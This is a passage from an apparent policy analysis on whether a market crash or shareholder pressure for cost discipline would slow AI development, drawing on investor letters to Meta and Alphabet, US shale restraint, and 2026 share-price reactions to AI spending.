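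The largest joint statement came in June, when more than 520 organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists among the signers environmental groups, community groups and Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It names no AI safety group. The letter mentions lost jobs and economic concentration, but its main concerns are energy, water and pollution. Construction unions, whose members build the data centres, are often on the other side, as Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes.

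Some Republicans have joined in. Senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium on data centre construction after his party's losses in the November midterms, and he has campaigned on electricity bills and liability for rogue AI agents. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes the economist Matt Hasan's warning not to confuse "a coalition demanding accountability and one prepared to halt construction nationally". Many of Hawley's possible allies only want technology companies to pay for their own power. But a company that pays the full cost of its power earns a lower return on the data centre, so even this milder demand could give shareholders another reason to object.

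### Shareholder proposals

Investors have also brought their complaints about AI to companies' annual meetings, but so far they haven't asked for lower spending. In 2026 As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, joined the Presbyterian Church (USA) and two investment firms in filing proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The proposals asked only for a report on how each company would keep its climate promises while its data centres used so much more electricity, though one supporter's language sounds like a call for cost discipline. Andrea Ranger of Trillium, one of the two firms, appealed to "disciplined, long-term decision-making" in Insurance Journal (2026). At Alphabet, 7.35% of votes supported the proposal, according to PRI, a network of investors.

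Others asked about the risks of AI itself. The Canadian investor group SHARE (2026) and two fund managers wanted Alphabet's board to take formal responsibility for overseeing AI. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, the conservative watchdog NLPC (2025) asked for a report on how the company obtains and uses data for AI. A proposal on the same subject at Meta got about 10% of the vote in 2026 (Barchart, 2026). Churches, pension funds and conservatives have all used shareholder proposals, mostly to ask for information. In 2026, Meta's and Alphabet's shareholders defeated every proposal that their boards opposed.

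The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' extra votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) recalculates the results without the shares that carry ten votes each, and only two change, one on executive pay and the other on giving every share one vote. Ordinary shareholders therefore didn't want the AI proposals either.

### What would have to be true

For cost discipline to slow AI, managers would have to cut spending when shareholders object, even where founders control the votes. The cuts would have to last, and they would have to reach the training of frontier models as well as data centres for paying customers. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agrees that a long fall in computing investment would slow AI a lot, but notes that share prices can crash without investment falling much. If only one company cut back, its rivals would also have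 to refrain from buying the chips and hiring the researchers it no longer paid for.

Remmelt's route would work only if a crash were so deep that AI companies lost their political influence, and the government didn't rescue them. Groups that distrust each other would then have to agree on a law and get it passed before investors came back.

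## The case that a market crash would hurt AI safety

Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a market crash could weaken the people needed to argue for laws restricting AI. He thought a fall in AI shares might modestly delay powerful AI, because start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money. But he also expected safety groups to lose funding, their warnings to look foolish, and new laws to become harder to pass for some years.

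Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more pessimistic about the delay. He argues in *Bubble Politics* that progress would survive a crash because the large developers have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing power, and many of their researchers care about more than pay. Safety advocates would then face much the same danger with less influence.

Neither Todd nor Leicht thinks AI is overhyped. Todd had about half of his share portfolio in AI companies and thought markets still underestimated the technology. But he expected that investors might sell if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year, or because of a recession unrelated to AI. Leicht adds that people can't invest in AI's success as a whole, only in particular companies, some of which can succeed only if others fail. For example, if the developers of AI models keep most of the revenue, companies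 that build products on those models will disappoint their investors. Those losses could frighten other investors into selling.

### Credibility

People who work on the risks of advanced AI have mostly earned politicians' trust by being right that AI would improve faster than expected. Leicht thinks a market crash could therefore damage that trust. To persuade politicians to take AI seriously, they have played down their doubts and repeatedly cited the most impressive test results and investment figures. If share prices collapse, a politician who remembers those briefings may conclude that the advisers were wrong about AI, even if the models are still improving.

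That conclusion could easily be mistaken, because a price war could cause the same crash and newspapers would report a burst bubble either way. Todd said a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but would hardly change how much he thought people should spend on safety. He expected others to react more strongly and to see advocates as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble.

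Leicht thinks a crash would hurt warnings of catastrophe most, because they depend on AI continuing to advance quickly. They also lack natural political support. Many on the right accept that AI is advancing quickly but dislike regulation, while many on the left favor regulation but suspect that talk of transformative AI is Silicon Valley marketing. A crash would give both groups another reason to ignore the warnings.

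There is a little evidence that politicians think this way. Leicht says that after the disappointing release of GPT-5, policymakers often asked what its failure meant for AI. However, they were reacting to one product, not a market crash.

Todd and Leicht disagree about what advocates should do. Todd suggested warning publicly that a crash was possible and being careful not to exaggerate what AI would do in the short term. Leicht thinks it is too late for that, because sceptics treat every new qualification as proof that the believers are backing down. He advises people who have made bold predictions to keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when interest revives. If they did, the people who know most about frontier models would be silent during the few months when Remmelt hopes to restrict those models.

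### Donors' exposure to AI shares

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. As far as Todd knew in 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, still held shares in Meta, and other donors owned part of Anthropic. Some donors choose such investments deliberately, a practice called mission hedging. They want to have the most money to give if AI advances quickly, when they expect safety work to matter most. But they have less to give when AI companies do badly.

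Todd thought an AI crash would probably come when other shares and cryptocurrencies were falling too, so donors might lose half their capital. Effective altruism had already lost one of its largest donors when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Todd expected an AI crash to cause a smaller funding shortage than the one that followed in 2023, but told safety organisations to plan for it. Cancelled projects could also damage morale and set off arguments within the movement, which would attract hostile press coverage and damage morale further.

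Some readers told Todd that donors should sell their AI shares. They also objected to holding them on ethical grounds, because a donor who owns AI shares stands to lose money if governments stop AI development. Todd shared some of this unease but thought selling would be very expensive. Suppose AI companies grow from 5% of a share index to half of it while the other companies' shares don't move. AI shares would rise nineteenfold, and the index would not quite double. A donor who put $1 million into AI shares would have $19 million to spend on safety, while one who bought the index would have $1.9 million. Selling also would not protect advocates' reputations.

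Donors' exposure has probably grown since then. On 20 November 2026, the shares that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away were worth roughly $118 billion. If the share price halved, the pledges would be worth about $59 billion less. The pledges don't commit all of this money to AI safety, and even half of it would be an enormous sum. The charities most at risk are therefore those that hire staff in expectation of gifts the founders haven't yet made. The conflict of interest has grown too, because a pause that lowered Anthropic's share price would reduce what its founders could give to groups that want a pause.

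### Government attention

Governments can lose interest in AI even if they still believe the experts. During a crash, politicians would be busy with unemployment, pensions and failing lenders, and could put off dealing with a danger that now seemed several years away. Congress rarely acts early in any case. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

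A financial crisis could be such a moment, but it would probably lead to financial laws. The article points out that a Republican president and congressional Democrats quickly agreed to put money into the financial system in 2008. Politicians could respond to that kind of emergency without discussing whether companies should test frontier models before releasing them.

Leicht also expects a crash to weaken support for the policies that help AI companies. Governments have eased energy and permitting rules for these companies and are important customers themselves. Officials justified this support by promising economic growth and an advantage over other countries. If share prices fell, environmental groups, unions and copyright holders could say that the government had wasted its effort on a fantasy. As politicians withdrew their support, investors would have more reason to worry about regulation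 and might sell again.

Leicht worries about what would replace current AI policies after a crash, though their end sounds like good news for anyone who wants AI to slow down. He expects populists on the left and right to use a crash to dismiss serious claims about AI's effects and to push for crackdowns on technology companies. He fears that anger about jobs or billionaires would produce laws that do little about catastrophic risks. For example, one state's limit on data centres does not make a developer test a model that it uses only internally.

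Remmelt wants to build his movement from the same anger. Part of the disagreement is over which laws would help. If general restrictions on AI companies make people safer, populists are useful allies. If safety depends on detailed rules about frontier models, populists could use up the political opportunity without achieving much. Some critics of the boom already present financial and catastrophic risk as competing concerns. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer complains that even politicians who criticise AI assume it will transform the world. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Scherer asks policymakers to decide before a crash to refuse bailouts.

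### Safety staff inside companies

A company that needs to save money may first lay off people whose work brings in no revenue, including most safety researchers. The best-known evidence is the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, although the teams that companies cut worked mainly on bias, privacy and other harms from existing products, not on controlling advanced AI.

Elon Musk laid off about half of Twitter's roughly 7,500 employees in November 2022, including all but one member of the team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms. He said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

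Meta's case is less clear. In September 2022 it broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, but said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Two months later it laid off 11,000 people to reduce costs.

The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and that Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said the 10,000 cuts were partly meant to bring costs into line with revenue. But in a recording Platformer obtained of an October 2022 meeting, an executive attributed the reorganisation to pressure from senior managers to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the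 number of people doing such work across the company.

These cases show that ethics teams are easy to cut, but not that a fall in AI investment would be especially bad for them. Microsoft was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI at the time, and its ethics team lost most of its staff before the layoffs began because the company was hurrying to use OpenAI's models. Safety teams can also fail when money is plentiful. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

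A crash would leave managers less money for safety staff, but a company that stopped rushing to release new models might interfere less with their work. A company that cut its safety staff and kept training at the same speed would be more dangerous than before the crash.

### What a crash might improve

AI companies would also have less money for lobbying, as Remmelt expects. Whether this helps AI safety depends on whether the companies or the safety groups lose more. Microsoft and Alphabet can pay lobbyists from the profits of their older businesses, whereas a charity that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares has no other funding. A crash that ruined small AI companies but spared the largest could widen the gap in resources between the industry and safety groups.

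Extra time might make up for some lost funding. Suppose safety groups spend 100 a year and dangerous AI is five years away, so they would spend 500 before it arrives. A crash delays it by two years but halves their budgets. If the budgets never recover, the groups spend only 350 over the seven years. If the budgets recover after two years, the groups spend 600 and have longer to learn from their mistakes. Todd made a similar point without the numbers, calling it a saving grace that the problems would come when timelines were lengthening and the risk was, he hoped, falling. Leicht would expect a much shorter delay, and if there were none, the groups would lose funding without gaining any time.

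A fall in share prices could also make it easier for researchers to leave AI companies. An engineer who would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares by joining a safety charity would forfeit only $1 million if the price halved. More people might then be willing to move, but donors who hold AI shares could afford to pay fewer of them. Some researchers might instead join or start another AI developer. The benefit to safety is therefore uncertain unless governments or donors without AI shares pay for the new jobs.

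Leicht concedes that "a little bubble burst could even prove productive" if serious people keep their credibility. He thinks politicians pay too much attention to released products. Some of the greatest dangers may come from models that a developer uses internally, before or instead of selling them. If a small crash made people stop judging AI by its latest product, advocates could explain these dangers more easily. He also admits that the scenario may not happen, since investors who sell one AI company may simply buy another.

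### Politicians' reactions in autumn 2026

AI shares fell several times in autumn 2026, while more politicians called for regulation. If a market fall makes AI seem less urgent, we would expect some of those politicians to have cited share prices as a reason to worry less.

President Donald Trump, the most prominent politician to dismiss the danger, did so on other grounds. On 14 September, when technology shares slipped after AI executives had called for a slowdown, he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and compared them to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). Republican lawmakers who were sceptical of the AI warnings questioned the executives' motives, as Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*.

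The largest one-day fall came on 5 November, two days after Democrats won the midterm elections. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4%. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended the day 11.9% below its October record. Chip makers did worst, with Nvidia losing 9.3% and its competitor AMD losing 17.3%.

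Most reports blamed politics for the sell-off. Nam (2026), in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, describes investors' fear that a Democratic Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres. Texas had just elected as governor Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate halt to new data-centre approvals. Wells Fargo estimates that the state has 27% of America's planned data-centre capacity. But the market had risen strongly the day before, when investors already knew the first election results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026) treated the cause of the sell-off as an open question.

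If politics caused the fall in AI shares, events happened in the reverse of the order Todd and Leicht feared. Voters turned against data centres while AI shares were near their peak, and the prospect of restrictions then brought prices down. This would support Leicht's view that AI shares depend on political support, but populism evidently grew without a crash.

Trump used the market's fall to attack the people who had voted for restrictions. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout* that he told them "you only have yourselves to blame" and said their retirement accounts had shrunk as a result. The next day he declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence, according to Mollman (2026) in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout*. Todd and Leicht had worried that people would see a crash as proof that AI didn't matter. Trump's argument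 instead assumes that AI is extremely valuable and that regulating it makes ordinary savers poorer. This could be more effective against safety laws, because it works even on people who believe AI is powerful.

Democrats drew a different lesson from the market's weakness. In mid-November, a scandal at Nvidia led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign (ABC News, *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff wrote that the sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), he uses this loss to argue that Congress should rule out a bailout and that regulators should act before a crisis. He still calls AI one of the largest economic transformations in history. He also lists companies' possible liability for harm done by their AI agents as a risk to investors.

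None of these politicians cited falling share prices as a reason to worry less about AI, but this is only weak evidence against Todd and Leicht. A 12% fall is much smaller than the 50% Todd had in mind, and it followed an election rather than a failure of the technology. Models were still improving quickly, so hardly anyone could present the sell-off as proof that AI had been a fantasy.

The autumn's financial proposals do fit the worry that a crash would turn attention towards other problems. On 29 October, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution on the dangers of an AI bubble. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) says that after a crash they want ordinary bankruptcy for failed AI companies, no golden parachutes for reckless executives, and help for workers and pension holders. The resolution also calls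 for more transparency to prevent future bubbles, but not for limits on frontier models. Even so, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, endorsed it alongside a teachers' union and several groups that want stricter financial regulation. If Congress followed the resolution, AI companies weakened by a crash could not count on a government rescue, which is one of the conditions for Remmelt's plan.

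## When investors demanded restraint before: Meta, Alphabet and US shale oil

Remmelt, Todd and Leicht disagree about a crash that hasn't happened. It is easier to check whether shareholders can get companies to spend less without a crash, because they have tried before. In late 2022, investors wrote open letters asking Meta and Alphabet to cut costs. By then, American shale oil companies had been limiting drilling for about two years to satisfy their investors, even when oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

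### Altimeter's letter to Meta

Facebook changed its name to Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the metaverse, a virtual world where people would meet and work, often wearing headsets. Meta gave the project to its Reality Labs division and warned that results might take 10 to 15 years. By October 2022, its share price had fallen 63% since January, about twice as far as the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies.

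On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, Altimeter's chief executive, published an open letter to Meta's board and to Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive. Altimeter held 2.5 million shares, or 0.11% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Needs to Slash Metaverse Spending to ‘Get Mojo’ Back,’ Shareholder Says* (2022). The stake was worth about $314 million at that morning's price. Gerstner proposed that Meta cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce capex by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion a year, and invest no more than $5 billion a year in the metaverse. He expected this to double free cash flow to $40 billion a year.

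Gerstner thought Meta had hired and spent carelessly while money was cheap. Cutting staff costs by a fifth would only return them to their mid-2021 level, and he didn't think anyone would call Meta understaffed then (Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* (2022)). He argued that Google, Twitter and Uber could also earn similar revenue with far fewer people (SiliconANGLE's *In letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta investor takes issue with the metaverse* (2022)).

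The size of Meta's investment in the metaverse worried him. Botros (2022), in *Less metaverse and more layoffs*, quotes him calling an estimated investment of over $100 billion in an unknown future "super-sized and terrifying". He wrote that people's confusion about what the metaverse was might not have mattered if Meta had been spending only $1 billion or $2 billion a year.

Gerstner was much keener on AI, writing that it was already improving Meta's products and would lead to important new ones. The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor To Meta* reports that he thought Meta had timed its growing AI investment well. He expected Meta to remain a leading investor in data centres and AI even with capex of $25 billion, according to Quartz (2022). But much of the capex he wanted to cut was for AI. Meta (2022) told analysts on a call that week that its capex had surged largely because it was building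 AI infrastructure. Gerstner was therefore asking Meta to pursue AI more cheaply and to give up most of the metaverse.

He closed by writing "We don't have any demands." He owned 0.11% of the company and its founder controls most of the votes, so he had little power to enforce any.

### What Meta cut

Two days later Meta (2022) announced plans that went against most of Gerstner's proposals. It expected capex of $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, up from $32 billion to $33 billion in 2022, with AI accounting for nearly all of the increase. It also expected Reality Labs to lose significantly more money, and planned to keep the number of employees roughly steady rather than reduce it. In the latest quarter, revenue had fallen 4% from a year earlier, operating profit had fallen 46%, and free cash flow had dropped from $9.5 billion to $173 million. Meta's shares lost 22% that week, according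 to the newsletter Equity Mates.

Then Zuckerberg changed course. On 9 November Meta laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. In February 2023 he promised a "year of efficiency", and Meta lowered its capex guidance for the year to $30–33 billion. It also announced up to $40 billion in additional share buybacks. The share price rose 23% the next day. In March Meta announced another 10,000 job cuts. By October 2023, Meta (2023) expected total expenses of $87–89 billion for the year, down from the $96–101 billion it had forecast two days after Gerstner's letter.

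The table compares Gerstner's proposals with Meta's annual results. Headcount is a rough substitute for staff costs, and Reality Labs' loss slightly understates what Meta spent on it, because the division has some revenue.

| | Gerstner's proposal | Meta in 2022 | Meta in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Costs down at least 20% | 86,500 employees at year end | 67,300 employees at year end |
| Capex | $25 billion or less | $32 billion | $28 billion |
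| Metaverse | $5 billion or less | $13.7 billion loss | $16.1 billion loss |
| Free cash flow | $40 billion | $18 billion | $43 billion |

Meta cut its staff by about as much as Gerstner had suggested and made roughly half the capex cut he wanted. On the metaverse it did the opposite of what he had suggested, but it still beat his target for free cash flow. Higher sales made up for much of the shortfall in cuts. In October 2023 Meta forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $36.5 billion to $40 billion, compared with $30 billion to $32.5 billion in its forecast a year earlier.

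Meta's shareholders gained from its restraint. The share price nearly tripled in 2023, but the Nasdaq 100 also rose by more than half that year, so part of the recovery had nothing to do with Meta's budget.

### How much the letter mattered

The order of events is weak evidence that Meta cut back because of the investor's letter. Botros reports that Meta was already considering layoffs that could affect 15% of its workforce. It had slowed hiring in May and had been giving up office space. When Meta published its plans two days after the letter, it still intended to spend more.

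Falling advertising income gave Zuckerberg a separate reason to cut. The average price of an ad on Meta's services had fallen 18% in a year. CFO Dive (2022) reports that the company also blamed the strong dollar, which reduces the value of foreign sales. At the previous year's exchange rates, Meta's revenue would have risen 2%.

Meta's accounts nevertheless support Gerstner's diagnosis. Operating profit in the third quarter of 2022 was about $4.8 billion lower than a year before. Revenue fell by $1.3 billion and costs rose by $3.5 billion, so profit would have fallen by a third even if revenue had held steady. Reality Labs' growing loss accounted for about $1 billion of the decline in profit, and the rest came from elsewhere in the company.

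Rising interest rates were another cause, and they hurt a project like the metaverse more than most. The US central bank kept its main rate near zero until March 2022, then raised it to almost 4% by early November. When investors can earn more elsewhere, they value distant profits less. If they want a return of 2% a year, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $82 to them today. If they want 5%, it is worth $61. When rates rise, shareholders are therefore likely to become less patient with a company that promises results in 10 to 15 years, even if no investor writes a letter.

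Zuckerberg could have ignored all of this, since Meta's board can't dismiss him, as Fortune (2024) points out. But the fall in the share price reduced his own wealth, which Botros estimates had dropped by over $70 billion since the company changed its name. The share price also mattered for keeping staff, whom Meta had paid $9 billion in shares in the first nine months of 2022.

The share price and the poor results probably influenced Zuckerberg far more than Gerstner did. Many other shareholders had already expressed the letter's concerns by selling. The letter may have helped by suggesting how much to cut, but it probably did no more than that. Because Zuckerberg controlled the votes, he could decide which cuts Meta made, and he kept the metaverse.

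### From the metaverse to AI

Four years after the letter, Reality Labs is losing more money than when Gerstner complained about it. It lost $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2022 and $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). It also had $443 million in revenue in the latest quarter, so it spent nearly $4.6 billion in three months, almost all of the annual limit Gerstner proposed. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts its total losses at close to $88 billion by the middle of the year, so Gerstner's estimate of over $100 billion no longer looks exaggerated.

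Meta now plans to spend less on Reality Labs, which it expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, slightly less than in 2025, and about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would release new virtual-reality devices only after major breakthroughs. But he wants to spend the savings on AI rather than return them to shareholders. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he described "personal superintelligence", his name for a very capable AI assistant for everyone, as the focus of Reality Labs too.

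The savings of 2023 were used in a similar way after a short delay. Meta first returned a good part of them to shareholders by buying back about $20 billion of its own shares that year. Capex then rose again as Meta built data centres for AI. By October 2026 the company expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion that year, more than four times the amount Gerstner had considered too high.

Even Meta's 2023 capex cut is weak evidence that investors restrained its AI work. Meta spent about $8 billion less than the midpoint of its October 2022 guidance, but it attributed the first part of that reduction to a cheaper data centre design, which would handle AI and its other computing in the same buildings. Shareholders may have encouraged Meta to look for a cheaper design, but buying the same computing power for less money doesn't slow AI work down.

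Meta's shareholders will soon have even less influence over Zuckerberg. In October 2026 the company announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it can sell to raise money or give to employees. Every existing shareholder will receive one for each share they own. Zuckerberg's holding companies had 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve the plan on their own, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026).

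Zuckerberg could also sell non-voting shares to pay a proposed Californian wealth tax, which could cost him about $12 billion, without giving up any control (Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). Some shareholders sued within days to block the share plan (Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). If they lose, Meta will be able to pay for data centres with new shares for years without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power.

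### TCI's letters to Alphabet

On 15 November 2022, Christopher Hohn of the British hedge fund TCI wrote to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. TCI owned about $6 billion of Alphabet's shares, much more than Altimeter had invested in Meta but only about 0.5% of Alphabet. Hohn's main complaint, PYMNTS reports, was that Alphabet's expenses had risen 18% in a year while its revenue had risen only 6%. He wrote that Alphabet had managed without cost discipline while revenue was growing by 23% a year, but now needed it.

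Hohn thought Alphabet had too many employees and paid them too much. The company had increased its staff by 20% a year since 2017, according to The Irish Times' *Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive head count and costs* (2022). He also wanted Alphabet to publish a target for its profit margin, buy back more shares and reduce the losses of Other Bets, the part of the company that holds its long-term projects (Bloomberg). The best known is Waymo, which develops driverless cars.

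As at Meta, managers had started cutting before the letter arrived. Pichai had said in September that he hoped to make the company 20% more efficient, as Data Center Dynamics reports, and in October Alphabet had announced that it would reduce hiring by more than half. On 20 January 2023 it announced 12,000 job cuts, and Hohn wrote again the same day. Fortune (2023) reports that he was encouraged but wanted Alphabet to go much further, since it had hired more than 30,000 people in the first nine months of 2022, more than twice the number it was now cutting.

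Waymo also cut costs. It laid off about 200 people in early 2023, roughly 8% of its staff, and later that year stopped most of its work on driverless lorries to concentrate on taxis. The operating loss of Other Bets fell from about $6.1 billion in 2022 to $4.1 billion in 2023. But Alphabet kept funding Waymo, and so did outside investors. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and it now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

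Waymo could still disappoint the people who bought its shares, because its valuation doesn't guarantee a profit. But Alphabet's managers have good reason to think they were right to resist Hohn, and they can remember this the next time shareholders ask them to stop paying for something expensive and unproven.

TCI's objection to Waymo's losses was the closest either letter came to attacking AI, which driverless cars depend on. TCI did not object to the technology itself, and its reported requests did not concern the data centres or general-purpose models that now take most of the industry's money. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Hohn's first letter. When Pichai announced the job cuts in January, he told staff that Alphabet had to direct its people and money to its highest priorities and described AI as a huge opportunity.

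### Capital discipline in US shale oil

Shale oil comes from dense rock, which companies break open by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. A new well's output often falls by more than half within a year, so companies have to keep spending on new wells to keep production steady.

During the 2010s, American shale companies borrowed heavily and sold new shares to drill as fast as they could. They produced a lot of oil but very little profit for their shareholders. In April 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand, the American oil price fell below zero for a day because traders had run out of places to store the oil. By then, many investors wanted companies to drill only as much as they could pay for from their own cash, and to use the rest to repay debts, buy back shares and pay dividends. The industry calls this capital discipline.

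Restraint in US shale faced a hard test in early 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and oil rose above $100 a barrel. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, surveys oil and gas companies in and around Texas every quarter. In March, the Dallas Fed (2022) found that companies needed an average of $56 a barrel to drill a new well at a profit. Oil averaged $103 during the survey. Nearly all of the companies could have made money by drilling more, and the US government was asking them to.

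The Dallas Fed asked executives why publicly traded producers were holding back anyway. Of the executives, 59% said the main reason was investor pressure to maintain capital discipline. Another 11% chose environmental, social and governance issues, and only 6% blamed government regulation, as the energy research group IEEFA (2022) notes. The survey also asked what oil price would persuade these producers to grow again, and 29% of the executives said growth did not depend on the price.

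These are opinions, many from people who don't run publicly traded oil producers. About a third of the companies that answered the survey sell services such as drilling. Oil executives might also prefer to blame investors for high petrol prices than admit that they were benefiting from them. In a separate Kansas City Fed survey, companies listed worker shortages, uncertain prices and problems with supplies alongside investor pressure as the main limits on growth. Some executives told the Dallas Fed that they couldn't choose a single cause.

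The production plans are better evidence. Large companies, which produce more than 80% of American oil, planned to increase output by a median of 6% in 2022, and a quarter of them planned no increase. Small companies planned a median increase of 15%. Costs can't explain the difference, because large companies could drill profitably with oil at $49 a barrel, while small ones needed $59.

Most small drillers are privately owned, while most large ones have public shareholders, so investor pressure would produce this pattern. Size is an imperfect guide to ownership, though, and it is easier to grow by 15% from a small base. But privately owned companies also added drilling rigs faster than publicly traded ones during 2021 and 2022. Their owners could take advantage of high prices without worrying about fund managers' reactions.

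Private drillers were too small to undo the effect of everyone else's restraint. If companies with 80% of production increase output by 6% and the rest by 15%, total production grows by about 8%. American output actually rose by about 6% in 2022, or roughly 0.6 million barrels a day. In 2014, when oil also cost around $100 for much of the year, output rose by about twice as many barrels.

Investors did not hold production down for long, however. American oil output reached a new record in 2023, even though companies kept spending carefully and used far fewer rigs than during the earlier boom. They had learned to drill longer wells and get more oil from each rig.

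### Conditions for restraint

Shareholders got their way most easily after results had turned bad. Meta's revenue was shrinking, Alphabet's costs were growing three times as fast as its sales, and shale investors had years of poor returns behind them. Weak cash flow alone may not be enough to make investors demand restraint. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) puts Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 at minus $2.1 billion, worse than at the time of the October 2022 sell-off. But this time the shares rose by as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Revenue had grown 26%. Meta had also spent less on capex that quarter than analysts expected, which may have helped.

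What rivals gain when a company cuts back also matters. A shale company that leaves oil in the ground can sell it later, and if its competitors hold back too, the price rises and they all benefit. Meta and Alphabet cut jobs while much of the technology industry was doing the same, so neither had to worry much about a rival hiring everyone it let go. An AI developer that expects the best model to win most of the customers has more reason to fear losing them to a rival if it cuts back.

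Managers who didn't need investors' money cut what they no longer believed in. Zuckerberg and Pichai laid off people they had hired for growth that never came, which they could do without giving up any ambition. They protected the metaverse and Waymo, the projects their critics most wanted to shrink. Zuckerberg now talks about AI as he once talked about the metaverse, so his record suggests that AI would be among the last things he cut.

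Shale companies had less choice about restraint because they depended more on outside capital. One executive told the Dallas Fed that private-equity funding for oil and gas had fallen by 70% to 80% over several years, and that independent companies couldn't rely on outside capital, so they should restrain their budgets. This dependence probably explains why spending restraint lasted for years in shale, while Meta's capex was rising again by 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and the neoclouds are more like the shale companies than like Meta in their dependence on outside capital.

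Shale investors also wanted their money back. They asked for dividends and lower debt, and companies couldn't spend that money on drilling. Gerstner wanted more free cash flow too, but he also wanted Meta to concentrate on AI, and Meta eventually spent so much on AI that it used up all the cash he had asked it to save.

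## Share-price falls after AI spending increases, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, 14 months after Mark Zuckerberg promised a year of efficiency, Meta raised its capital spending guidance for the year from $30–37 billion to $35–40 billion. It also warned that its newest AI products would take years to make much money. Revenue was growing by 27%, but the shares fell 11% the next day. Three months later Meta raised the bottom of its guidance again, and it spent $39 billion that year.

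Much the same has happened several times since, at Meta and other companies. The table lists the main episodes, and its last column shows what each company forecast or spent afterwards. Price moves outside normal trading hours are less reliable, because few people trade then and the price can easily reverse.

| Date | Company | News about spending | Share price | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
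| April 2024 | Meta | 2024 guidance raised from $30–37 billion to $35–40 billion | Down 11% | $37–40 billion in July |
| January 2025 | Nvidia | None (DeepSeek sell-off) | Down 17% | Meta, a big customer, raised 2025 guidance from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion in April |
| October 2025 | Meta | 2025 guidance raised from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion, with faster growth to come | Down 11% | $115–135 billion for 2026, announced in January |
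| January 2026 | Microsoft | Quarterly capex up 66%, to $37.5 billion | Down 10% | $45.2 billion in the third quarter |
| February 2026 | Amazon | About $200 billion for 2026, after $131 billion in 2025 | Down 6% | About $220 billion by October |
| June 2026 | Oracle | Up to $95 billion for its next fiscal year, after $56 billion | Down 7% before trading opened | Over $30 billion of new AI contracts by September |
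| July 2026 | Alphabet | 2026 guidance raised from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion | Down 2% after hours | Still up to $205 billion in October |
| October 2026 | Meta | 2026 guidance raised from $130–145 billion to $135–145 billion | Down 7% | Next forecast due in early 2027 |
| October 2026 | Alphabet | Record quarterly capex of $51.4 billion | Down nearly 13% | Next forecast due in early 2027 |

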